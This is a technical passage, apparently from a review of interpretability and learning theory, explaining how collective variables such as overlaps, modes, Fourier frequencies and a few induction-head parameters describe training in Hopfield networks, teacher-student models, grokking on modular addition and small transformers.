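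Suppose the network is exactly in one of its stored patterns. Each neuron receives a signal of size 1 from that pattern. Every other pattern contributes a small random term of size about 1/√N, and together these terms have a typical size of √α. At α = 0.1 the noise is about 0.32, which is enough to flip slightly fewer than one neuron in a thousand. But each flipped neuron weakens the signal and changes the noise, so more neurons flip. At zero temperature the final overlap satisfies

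m = erf(m/√(2αr)),

where erf is an S-shaped curve similar to tanh, and r measures how much the feedback amplifies the noise. Without feedback, r would be 1.

For small α the feedback has little effect, and at α = 0.05 only about four neurons in a million are wrong. At α = 0.138, r has risen to about 1.5, but the overlap m is still 0.967, so fewer than 2% of neurons are wrong. Above α = 0.138, the only solution is m = 0. A network of 1,000 neurons can thus recall about 138 random patterns almost perfectly, but if it stores a few more, it can recall none of them. Amit and colleagues note that the true limit may be slightly higher, because their approximation breaks down at very low temperatures.

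The theory of the loaded network needs three kinds of variable: the overlap m, the noise r, and a number q that measures how firmly the neurons hold their states, whatever those states are. In an overloaded network, q is positive and m is zero, so the neurons are frozen in an arrangement that resembles none of the memories. Physicists call this state a spin glass. The theory's equations describe only stable states, so they predict how accurate a completed recall will be but not how the network reaches it.

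The network also has stable states that are not stored patterns. One example is a mixture of three random stored patterns, in which each neuron takes the value that at least two of them share. This mixture agrees with each pattern at three quarters of the neurons, so its overlap with each is 0.5. Every neuron then receives half the sum of its three pattern values, which has the same sign as the majority, so the mixture sustains itself. In networks with few patterns, Amit and colleagues found that such mixtures are stable only below T = 0.46, and that their number grows at least exponentially with the number of patterns. Between T = 0.46 and T = 1, the stored patterns and their mirror images are the only stable states, so moderate noise removes the mixtures.

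About 10% of Hopfield's runs from random starting states ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. A mixture is easy to recognize from its overlaps, because three of them are sizable at once. Overlaps are less informative about a spin-glass state, where they are all close to zero.

### A student network and its teacher

A teacher-student model applies the idea of an overlap to training. The teacher is a network with fixed weights that supplies the right answers, and the student is a similar network that learns from them. Saad and Solla solved the model for networks with one hidden layer in the mid-1990s, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*.

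The student has N inputs and K hidden units. Hidden unit i has a weight vector wᵢ and computes xᵢ = wᵢ · z for the input vector z. It then passes the result through an S-shaped activation function g, and the network's output is the sum of the g(xᵢ). The teacher has M hidden units with weight vectors Bₙ, which compute yₙ = Bₙ · z. The inputs are random and each example is used once. Three sets of overlaps describe the two networks:

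- Rᵢₙ = wᵢ · Bₙ, between a student unit and a teacher unit
- Qᵢₖ = wᵢ · wₖ, between two student units
- Tₙₘ = Bₙ · Bₘ, between two teacher units, which never changes.

After each example, gradient descent changes the student's weights by (η/N)δᵢz, where

δᵢ = g′(xᵢ) × (teacher's output − student's output).

Taking the dot product with Bₙ shows that Rᵢₙ changes by (η/N)δᵢyₙ. This change depends on the input only through the K values xᵢ and the M values yₙ. With many random inputs, these values follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and their covariances are the overlaps. For instance, the average of xᵢyₙ is Rᵢₙ. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so the average change in every overlap is a function of the overlaps alone.

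Individual examples still push the overlaps up or down at random, but each push is of order 1/N and the randomness averages out over many examples, so the equations become exact as N grows. Saad and Solla write them out in full in a short companion paper, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*. For a student and teacher with three hidden units each, they track nine student-teacher overlaps and six student-student overlaps. These 15 variables are enough whether the student has 1,000 inputs and 3,000 weights or a million inputs and 3 million weights.

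### The plateau and specialization

Saad and Solla followed a student with three hidden units as it learned from a teacher with three perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. The error fell quickly at first, then stayed nearly constant for a long time. On this plateau, for a small learning rate, the error is 0.0203, every student unit has an overlap of 1/√15 (about 0.26) with every teacher unit, and student units have an overlap of 0.2 with one another. The student units are interchangeable copies of the same blend of all three teacher units.

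This arrangement is unstable. If one student unit's overlap with one teacher unit rises by 0.01 and its overlaps with the other two fall by 0.005, the error barely changes at first, but the difference between the overlaps grows exponentially. Eventually each student unit specializes, as physicists call it, matching a single teacher unit with an overlap of 1 and the others with an overlap of 0, and the error falls to zero.

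Specialization breaks a symmetry, as magnetic ordering does. Three student units can pair with three teacher units in six equally good ways, and tiny differences in the initial weights determine which pairing occurs. The order parameter, the difference between a student unit's largest overlap and its other overlaps, is zero on the plateau and positive afterwards. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* describes a similar transition in networks at thermal equilibrium, where the control parameter is the number of training examples and the overlaps jump from equal to unequal values.

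The plateau also limits what a closed theory can predict in practice, even when its equations are exact. Saad and Solla started theirs with overlaps that differed by less than 10⁻¹². Measuring the overlaps on the plateau to three decimal places would not reveal which teacher unit each student unit would match, or when the plateau would end. Small errors in the overlaps grow exponentially, as described earlier for approximately closed variables.

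The outcome also depends on the architecture. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) covers students with more hidden units than their teachers. With S-shaped activation functions, training in effect fits the surplus units to teacher units that don't exist. With ReLU, the function max(0, x), all the student's units keep some overlap with the teacher's. The same overlaps describe both cases, but the law governing them changes with the activation function.

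### Learning one mode at a time

The third model is a deep linear network, which has no activation functions. It multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, so it can only represent linear relationships. Its training is still nonlinear because the weights of different layers multiply each other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves this training exactly for suitable starting weights.

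Their collective variables come from the correlations between the inputs and the desired outputs. The singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, splits the matrix of these correlations into modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern and has a strength s. In data about living things, for example, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, along with the properties that distinguish them, and a weaker mode might separate birds from fish.

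Let u be the strength with which a network with one hidden layer currently represents a mode. It starts near zero and should end at s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and each mode starts with its own separate direction among the hidden units, then the modes do not affect one another. If the two layers also start with equal strength, each mode follows the law

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

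where τ is one over the learning rate. This is the law of the two-weight network with equal starting weights, whose target was s = 2. Its solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀),

where u₀ is the starting value. The curve is S-shaped: growth is slow while u is small, because the rate is proportional to u, and slow again as u approaches s.

A mode reaches half its final strength at the time

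t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

Suppose the learning rate is 0.001, so that τ = 1,000 passes through the data. Suppose also that two modes, with s = 4 and s = 1, both start at 0.001. The strong mode is half learned after about 1,040 passes, and the weak one after about 3,450. When the strong mode is 90% learned, at about 1,310 passes, the weak one has reached about 1% of its final strength. Training therefore looks like a series of steps, although every mode grows throughout.

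Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations of a network that had 32 hidden units and 1,000 outputs. The second layer alone had 32,000 weights, while the theory needed at most 32 mode strengths. The network followed the predicted curves reasonably well when it started from small random weights, where the modes do compete. A nonlinear network with tanh units did too, with some delay. Saxe and colleagues caution that this agreement probably depends on the task.

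According to Simon and colleagues, later work found that smaller initial weights and greater depth both strengthen the tendency to learn one component at a time. Nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, although the components they learn are usually not the modes of a linear calculation.

### Variables known in advance

In all three models, theorists know the reference patterns before they examine the network. Hopfield chose the memories, Saad and Solla chose the teacher, and Saxe and colleagues calculated the modes from the data. They therefore do not have to search the network for its variables, which is the main task of interpretability research.

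The search could be hard even in these simple models. Suppose someone receives the weights of a Hopfield network that stores five random patterns, but not the patterns themselves. The leading eigenvectors of the weight matrix span the five-dimensional space that contains the patterns. But the five eigenvalues are nearly equal, so the eigenvectors are generally mixtures of patterns. Separating the patterns requires more information, such as the fact that every entry is +1 or −1.

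Training data for a real task usually doesn't come from a teacher network whose hidden units can be compared with the student's. The modes of a deep linear network require only the data, but correlations between inputs and outputs do not determine what a nonlinear network will learn. The three models therefore show that variables describing what a network has learned can obey closed equations, but they give no general method for finding such variables.

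### When the network is as wide as its input

Saad and Solla's reduction works because the network has few hidden units. The number of overlaps grows as the square of the number of units, so in a wide network the overlaps are no simpler than the weights. For example, in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) simulated a student with 50 inputs and 200 hidden units, which had 10,000 weights but 40,000 student-teacher overlaps.

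Zhou and colleagues therefore tracked the distribution of the overlaps rather than each overlap separately. They divided the teacher's function into a linear part, a quadratic part and higher-order parts. The student learns the linear part first, and the only type of variable needed during this stage is the sum of all the overlaps divided by the number of hidden units. The student-teacher version of this variable moves toward its target at a rate proportional to the remaining gap. The student then learns the quadratic part, for which the variables are sums of squared overlaps.

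The theory closes in these stages because the individual overlaps are small and Gaussian, so their mean and variance determine their distribution. In simulations with 400 hidden units and 100 inputs, the predicted error matched the actual error until the error plateaued. By then the student has learned the best quadratic approximation to its teacher, but no student unit resembles any particular teacher unit. The quadratic part constrains only certain sums over all the units, and many different sets of weights can satisfy those constraints.

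If the activation function has no higher-order parts, the closed equations describe training to the end. Otherwise, specialization follows, in which some overlaps become much larger than the rest. The distribution is then no longer Gaussian, and the equations fail. Zhou and colleagues found no small closed system to replace them, but can describe training again once each student unit has settled into a match with one teacher unit.

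They can, however, estimate when specialization begins. Let r be the lowest order above quadratic that the activation function contains, and let k be the number of hidden units, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs. At a fixed learning rate, the waiting time grows as

k^(1 + r/2) / (log k)^((r − 2)/2).

With r = 3, going from 200 to 400 units makes the wait about five times longer. Simulations with up to 560 hidden units followed this formula for r from 3 to 6. The formula is useful as a partial theory because it predicts when individual features will appear, though not how they develop. But the simple description fails just when individual units acquire distinct features, which is a reason for caution about the larger proposal.

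In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) study what such networks can learn from a given amount of data if they use it optimally. Below a critical amount of data, the student again learns a roughly quadratic approximation. Above it, the student's hidden units begin to match the teacher's, starting with the teacher units that most influence the output. In networks with several hidden layers, the layers nearest the input specialize first.

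Real training algorithms may not reach these optimal solutions. For some teachers, every algorithm that Barbier and colleagues tested became stuck in an unspecialized state. Deeper networks also require more order parameters, because products of weight matrices can be learned partly independently of the matrices themselves. To keep the theory manageable for three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues removed the linear and quadratic parts of the activation function, which excludes the standard activation functions.

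*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) also uses overlaps to study restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn to reproduce the distribution of their data, and dense Hopfield networks, a modern version of the original memory model. The student network is given only limited information about its teacher's architecture, but the theorist still needs the teacher's weights to define the overlaps.

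### Signs of feature learning without a teacher

Some recent variables do not require a teacher. Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, average the hidden-layer activations over all the training examples in each of two classes and use the squared distance between the two averages. Calculating it requires only the activations and the class labels.

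The theory treats a trained network as a random draw from a distribution over weights, in which a temperature determines how closely the network must fit its training data. For 1,000 photographs of airplanes and automobiles, the predicted distance between the two classes grows as the fit gets tighter, peaks at an intermediate temperature, and then falls. Earlier experiments found a similar pattern during ordinary training, where the classes first moved apart and then came closer together as the network learned the hardest examples.

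The peak seems to reflect learned features, since it nearly vanishes if the labels are random and disappears in the limit of infinite width, where training no longer changes the hidden representations appreciably. The network's average predictions do not show this difference because they have the same form as those of an infinitely wide network, apart from one rescaled constant. The distance is less useful if the raw data already separate the classes, as with handwritten zeros and ones. It also summarizes the whole hidden layer in a single number, so it can indicate that a network has learned features but not which ones.

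Singular values of the weight matrices come closer to identifying what a network has learned. They measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along different directions. In a large random matrix they form a continuous band with sharp edges. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) calculates how training pushes a few singular values out of this band. Each outlier marks a direction that learning has shaped, and an observer can find that direction without knowing what the network was supposed to learn.

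In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the random band stayed in place while the outliers moved. Networks of width 256 and 2,048 behaved similarly, so the outliers pass at least one test of invariance. But Lauditi and colleagues found that training reshaped the whole band in networks for tasks with many possible outputs, namely GPT-style language models and classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has many more classes than CIFAR-10. In those networks, a few outliers are not enough to separate what the model has learned from its random background.

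## Modular addition: Fourier features and delayed generalization

In the solvable models, theorists knew the variables in advance. For modular addition, interpretability researchers first found the features by reverse-engineering trained networks, and theorists then tried to derive them.

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1. The network receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and has to output their sum modulo p. There are only p² possible input pairs, so researchers can train on some of them and test on all the rest. A network can memorize the answers to the training pairs, but that doesn't help it with the others.

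*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) found that networks trained on small tasks of this kind can fit their training data perfectly while doing no better than chance on new questions, then reach perfect accuracy on the new questions after much more training. This delayed generalization became known as grokking. Networks with less training data took longer to generalize.

### Adding on a circle

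Networks learn to do modular addition by adding angles on a circle. For addition modulo 7, the numbers 0 to 6 can be spaced evenly around the circle, 51.4 degrees apart, which puts 3 at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1. These angles add up to 411.4 degrees, a full turn plus 51.4. Since 1 is at 51.4 degrees, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1.

To pick an answer, the network scores every candidate c by

cos(2πk(3 + 5 − c)/7),

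where the frequency k is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 6 winds around the circle. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

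With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbors. Adding k = 2 raises the lead to 1.60, because the candidates that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. Combining frequencies matters more when p is large, since at p = 113 any single frequency gives a lead of only about 0.0015.

The network also needs to get the cosine of a sum from the two separate numbers, and it can use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. For 3 and 5 at k = 1, this gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, the cosine of 51.4 degrees.

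### Five frequencies in a transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer that performs addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. The network soon fit its training pairs but took about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the data, to generalize.

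The network first turns each number into an embedding, a list of 128 learned values. Nanda and colleagues tracked how each value changed as the input number went from 0 to 112, and used a Fourier transform to split the resulting curve into waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 each mostly followed a single frequency. The network produces about 1.4 million final scores, one for each candidate answer to each pair of inputs, and a weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of their variance.

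Erasing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher. Erasing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the remaining components were mostly noise left over from memorization.

Nanda and colleagues then went back through the training run and calculated two progress measures. The restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the scores, so it measures how well the new circuit works by itself. The excluded loss, calculated on the training data, removes only those five. Removing them should do little harm to a network that has memorized the answers, since memorization is spread over many frequencies.

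For the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss fell with the training loss, so the network was memorizing. From then until epoch 9,400, accuracy on new pairs hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall. The network was gradually replacing its memorized answers with the circular algorithm. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorization, and the test loss finally dropped suddenly. The jump in accuracy therefore came after the circular algorithm had formed.

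Nanda and colleagues could not have used either measure to forecast that jump, because both require the five frequencies, which they read from the finished network. They say they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, this is typical of progress measures.

The same review describes a more predictive account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one. The generalizing circuit forms more slowly, but it fits the data equally well with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favors it. This advantage should disappear if there are few enough answers to memorize. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a grokked network would return to memorization if training continued on a much smaller dataset, and their experiments confirmed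 this.

### A critical amount of data

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, built an effective theory whose only variables are the embeddings. They worked it out for ordinary addition, in a network that adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder that produces the answer.

Suppose the inputs are 0 to 3 and the training data include 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, which both equal 2. If the decoder gives different answers for different embedding sums, the network can fit both examples only if E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁, where Eᵢ is the embedding of i. Similarly, fitting 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 requires E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂. Together, these conditions space the four embeddings evenly along a line. Then E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂, so a network that has also learned 1 + 2 will get 0 + 3 right without training on it.

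Liu and colleagues turn these conditions into an effective loss, the average of

|Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²

over all training pairs with i + j = m + n, divided by the total squared size of the embeddings. They assume that training moves the embeddings downhill on this loss, whatever the decoder is doing. In the language of the tests above, they assume closure for the embeddings instead of deriving it.

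The theory makes two predictions from the list of training pairs alone, before any training. For numbers from 0 to 9, it predicts that the data will probably determine an evenly spaced line only if they include more than about 40% of the possible pairs. Trained networks showed a transition at about the same fraction. The second prediction is the training time, calculated from the rate at which the slowest part of the embeddings settles into place. Networks did learn faster with more data, as predicted, but the number of steps differed from the prediction, perhaps because the theory leaves out the decoder.

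The critical amount of data explains whether a network generalizes but not why it first memorizes. To study that, Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates and weight decay and mapped the outcomes. Depending on the settings, the network generalized promptly, grokked, only memorized, or failed to fit even the training data. This map is empirical and not derived from the effective loss.

### A first-order transition

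In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) treat modular addition as a problem in equilibrium physics. They add random noise to training and train until the distribution of the weights stops changing. Their order parameter Φ is the squared strength of a given frequency in a hidden unit's input weights.

For each frequency, the quantity that equilibrium minimizes has the form

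AΦ − BΦ² + CΦ³.

The first term penalizes larger weights, and the second rewards better predictions. The third is an extra penalty, which Rubin and colleagues chose partly because it keeps the mathematics of different frequencies separate. With A = C = 1 and B = 2, the expression equals Φ(Φ − 1)², which is zero at both Φ = 0 and Φ = 1 and positive in between. If B is slightly smaller, the lowest point is at Φ = 0, and if it is slightly larger, the lowest point is near Φ = 1. The preferred strength therefore jumps as B passes 2, whereas the magnetization of the Ising magnet grows continuously from zero. Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition, and boiling water is a familiar example.

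As some units acquire a frequency, the network's error shrinks, which reduces the benefit B to the other units. This produces a mixed phase, like droplets in a vapor, in which some units represent the frequency and others still fluctuate around zero. In a calculation for p = 401, the mixed phase begins when the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The error falls by 30% between these two values.

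Rubin and colleagues can calculate the location of the transition from the size of the network, the noise and p, without using a trained network. For modular addition, however, they checked this calculation by solving their own equations numerically, and compared only the form of the weights with earlier experiments. They tested the theory directly on a different task, training 200 student networks to learn a cubic function, and it matched the results well up to the transition. The theory also treats all p² pairs as training data, which leaves no unseen pairs for testing. It explains why features might appear suddenly, but it doesn't include training time or the gap between training and test accuracy.

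### Which frequencies, and in what order

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) derives the order in which a network learns its frequencies, for networks with one hidden layer whose weights start close to zero. At first every hidden unit is dormant, meaning too weak to affect the output. Each dormant unit slowly aligns with whatever best matches the remaining error, and the one that grows fastest becomes active. The loss then drops, the error changes, and the units that are still dormant realign to match the new error.

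What they align with depends on how the inputs encode the numbers. Kunin and colleagues take a list of p values as a template and represent the number a by shifting the template by a places. Each frequency in the template has a strength s. The theory predicts that networks learn the frequencies in decreasing order of s, that learning each one lowers the loss by s²/p, and that, other things being equal, the wait for each is at least proportional to 1/s³.

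One test used p = 20 and a template with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 at strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. In theory, the loss should start at about 6.56 and fall by 5, then 1.25, then 0.31. The network learned the three frequencies in the predicted order, and its training closely matched a simulation of the theory. As with the modes of a deep linear network, these variables can be calculated from the data before training starts.

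The theory predicts no order among the frequencies for the usual encoding, in which each number is a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, because that template contains every frequency with equal strength. The random initial weights presumably determined which five frequencies appeared in the network of Nanda and colleagues, much as a stray field determines which way a magnet points. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) supports this, reporting that in networks trained on every pair, the hidden units were spread almost evenly over all the frequencies.

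Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extend the theory to sequences of L operations from any finite group, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. In place of frequencies, a general group has irreducible representations, the smallest sets of matrices that combine in the same way as the operations. The network should next learn the representation with the largest value of

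s^(L+1) / (Cn)^((L−1)/2),

where s is again its strength in the encoding, n is the size of its matrices, and C is 1 if the representation is equivalent to its complex conjugate and 2 if not. When all strengths are equal, small representations come first. A representation with n = 1 beats one with n = 2 and the same C by a factor of 1.4 for two operations and 5.7 for six. Marchetti and colleagues argue that this is why earlier researchers, who used two operations, had difficulty seeing any order.

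The theory also gives the width a network needs to learn the task perfectly. Adding two numbers modulo 20 takes 60 hidden units, and adding three takes 160. In 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups, the networks' success scaled with width roughly as predicted. But the proofs assume that the activation functions are polynomial, that the starting weights are extremely small, and that units stay aligned with a representation once they become active. As in the work of Kunin and colleagues, the networks were trained on every possible input, so nothing in the theory corresponds to grokking.

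The theory in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) covers data that the network has not seen. In this theory, the output layer first fits the training data using the random responses of the hidden units, which amounts to memorization. Weight decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect, and the small remaining error trains the hidden units. A network trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 71 grokked with weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

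During the next stage, each hidden unit independently climbs an energy function that measures how strongly its responses correlate with the correct answers. Tian proves that, for odd p and squared activations, every peak of this function is a single frequency and all the peaks have the same height. Once the network has learned some of the frequencies, only the missing ones remain as peaks. The theory thus derives the features that Nanda and colleagues found empirically, but chance again determines which of them a network learns.

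Tian also proves that a number of training pairs proportional to p log p is enough to preserve the peaks. The fraction of all pairs that a network needs should then shrink as log p / p, so at p = 127 it should be about 64% of its value at p = 71. Experiments with many values of p and several other groups followed this curve. The theorem does not fix the constant of proportionality, so it predicts how the required fraction changes with p but not its value at any given p. The 40% threshold of Liu and colleagues is specific to their small task.

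### Predicting the delay

None of these theories can predict the epoch at which a network like Nanda and colleagues' will generalize. The overall size of the weights may be the best predictor of the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) starts from the fact that weight decay shrinks weights by a roughly constant percentage at each step. If memorization needs large weights and the general rule needs only small ones, the delay should be proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the two sizes.

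By the paper's measure, the memorizing solution was about 2.5 times as large in networks that learned multiplication modulo 97 as in networks that learned addition. The delay was about 3.5 times as long, in line with the formula. On sparse parity, another task, the theory predicts grokking only if the memorizing and generalizing solutions differ in size, and none of the networks grokked. But forecasting the delay with the formula requires knowing the size of the generalizing solution, which usually means having already trained a network that generalizes.

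The features and the delay also seem to be partly independent. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compared networks that grokked modular addition with networks that learned it steadily, and found the same Fourier features in both. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) shortened the delay, and in some cases removed it, by restricting the architecture to match the symmetries of the task. Conversely, *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports delayed generalization in linear regression, which has no hidden layer where features could form. Delayed generalization alone therefore doesn't establish that a network has learned new features.

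### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can use the same frequencies in different circuits, so the frequencies alone may not be enough for a theory. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the algorithm described above the clock. The clock has to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which attention makes possible. When they replaced a transformer's attention with a constant, the transformer learned a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

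The pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle. In the example modulo 7, the pairs (3, 5) and (0, 1) both add up to 1, but their midpoints lie in opposite directions from the center, at 205.7 and 25.7 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to find that line, and taking absolute values makes its two ends equivalent. The lines for different sums divide the disk into slices.

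But the midpoint is close to the center if the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, and then the line is hard to identify. The score becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor depends on the difference between the inputs, and the second is the clock's score. At k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a lead of 0.38 for both 3 + 5 and 0 + 1. The pizza's lead is 0.23 for 3 + 5 and 0.34 for 0 + 1. Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the embedding in the network with constant attention. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

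Zhong and colleagues then mixed ordinary and constant attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention increased, networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. This share acts as a control parameter, and the sensitivity of the scores to a − b acts as an order parameter that separates the two circuits. The switch would not show up in accuracy, because both circuits can reach 100%.

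Despite this objection, a theory in frequencies can still predict the network's answers, because both circuits favor the candidate that maximizes the same cosine. It needs an additional variable for the type of circuit if it must also predict the network's confidence on each pair, or which pairs the network will get wrong after damage. When only one circle was left, the pizza network failed at particular differences between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

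An effective theory can leave out other details, such as the exact phase of each hidden unit's wave, which determines where the wave peaks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with random phases gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of units grows, provided each unit's output phase is the sum of its two input phases.

Some researchers think the two circuits are versions of one algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that both approximate the same map, from the two input angles to the angle of their sum, and differ only in the intermediate steps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a general scheme in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers. The number of frequencies needed grows only as the logarithm of p. The paper found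 that this scheme fit every architecture tested.

Many of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained had no clear circles, which makes them a harder case for the theory. Only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers met their standard for a circular embedding, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. This strict standard requires each of the four main directions of the embedding to be almost a pure wave, so some networks that fail it may still rely on a few frequencies in mixed form. Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of the networks without clear circles to future work.

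## Induction heads: a transformer's training reduced to three numbers

Unlike modular addition, which researchers set as a task for small networks, the induction circuit forms on its own in ordinary language models as they train on text. In a simplified transformer, theorists have reduced its formation to the growth of three numbers.

### Attention and the copying rule

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. An attention head moves information between these vectors. It multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a query and each earlier token's vector by another to get a key. Each earlier token's score is the dot product of its key with the query. The head raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 3, 0 and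 0 become weights of about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05. The head outputs the weighted average of the earlier tokens' information.

In the earlier example, where "Ada" reappears after "Ada Lovelace", the later head's query at the second "Ada" matches the key at "Lovelace". An induction circuit normally needs two layers, because the vector for "Lovelace" contains nothing about "Ada" until the early head adds that information.

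*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed this circuit through the training of 34 transformers. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability known as in-context learning. The gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. Some predictions got worse, as in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and the models now wrongly predicted a third "Dursley".

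When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, this shows that a finished model needs the heads, but not that their formation created the ability. Olsson and colleagues also changed how the heads form, by letting each key include part of the previous token's key, so that the early head was no longer needed to supply that information. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models acquired it sooner. For large models, the evidence was only correlational. Olsson and colleagues compared the jump to ice melting but had no equation for it.

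### From 28D² weights to 19 numbers

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives such equations for a minimal version of the task. Each training sequence has N items, each followed by its label, and ends by repeating one of the items. The network has to output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors of D numbers, new in every sequence, so memorizing them doesn't help. Each item also carries a random position vector p, and its label carries Mp, where M is a fixed matrix that swaps the two halves of a vector. A head can use M to match each label to its item.

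The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an output layer. Each head uses a single matrix in place of the usual separate query and key matrices. Its output is concatenated with the existing vector instead of added to it, so the vector's length doubles at each layer, from 2D to 4D to 8D. The two attention matrices have (2D)² = 4D² and (4D)² = 16D² weights, and the output matrix has 8D × D = 8D². The total is 28D², or 28,672 weights at D = 32.

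Muşat and colleagues prove that 19 numbers describe all of these weights throughout training, however large D and N are. They assume that every weight starts at zero and that each training step follows the gradient averaged over all possible data rather than a sample. They also assume that rotating all the items and labels together, or rotating the position vectors, does not change the distribution of the data.

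The proof uses this symmetry. Let G be a D × D block of the average gradient that relates item and label vectors to one another, and let E be any D × D rotation or reflection matrix. Applying E to all the items and labels leaves the data distribution unchanged, so G is unchanged. The same transformation turns G into EᵀGE, so G = EᵀGE for every E.

With D = 2, the block has four entries:

G = [a b; c d].

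Flipping the sign of the second coordinate turns b and c into −b and −c, so both must be zero. Swapping the two coordinates exchanges a and d, so they must be equal. The block is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, described by one number instead of four. The same reasoning reduces a D × D block from D² numbers to one. Blocks that relate position vectors are less restricted, because only rotations that preserve the link between p and Mp are allowed. This leaves two numbers, one multiplying the identity and one multiplying M. Blocks that mix items or labels with positions must be zero, because flipping the sign of every item and label would flip the sign of these blocks. In all, the first attention layer has three numbers left, the second has 12 and the output layer has four.

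The argument works only if the current weights already have this pattern. Zero weights have it, and each training step adds a gradient with the same pattern, so weights that start at zero always keep it. The 19 numbers determine all the weights, and therefore the next training step, so they are exactly closed. Closure holds only for a special family of starting states, as with the two-weight network that starts with equal weights.

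### The three numbers that grow

In training runs with ordinary random batches of data, three of the 19 numbers grew much larger than the rest, and each does one job in the induction circuit:

- α sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it, in the first attention layer.
- β sets how strongly the final item attends to the label that has retrieved a matching item, in the second attention layer.
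- γ sets how strongly the output layer passes on the label that the second attention layer retrieves.

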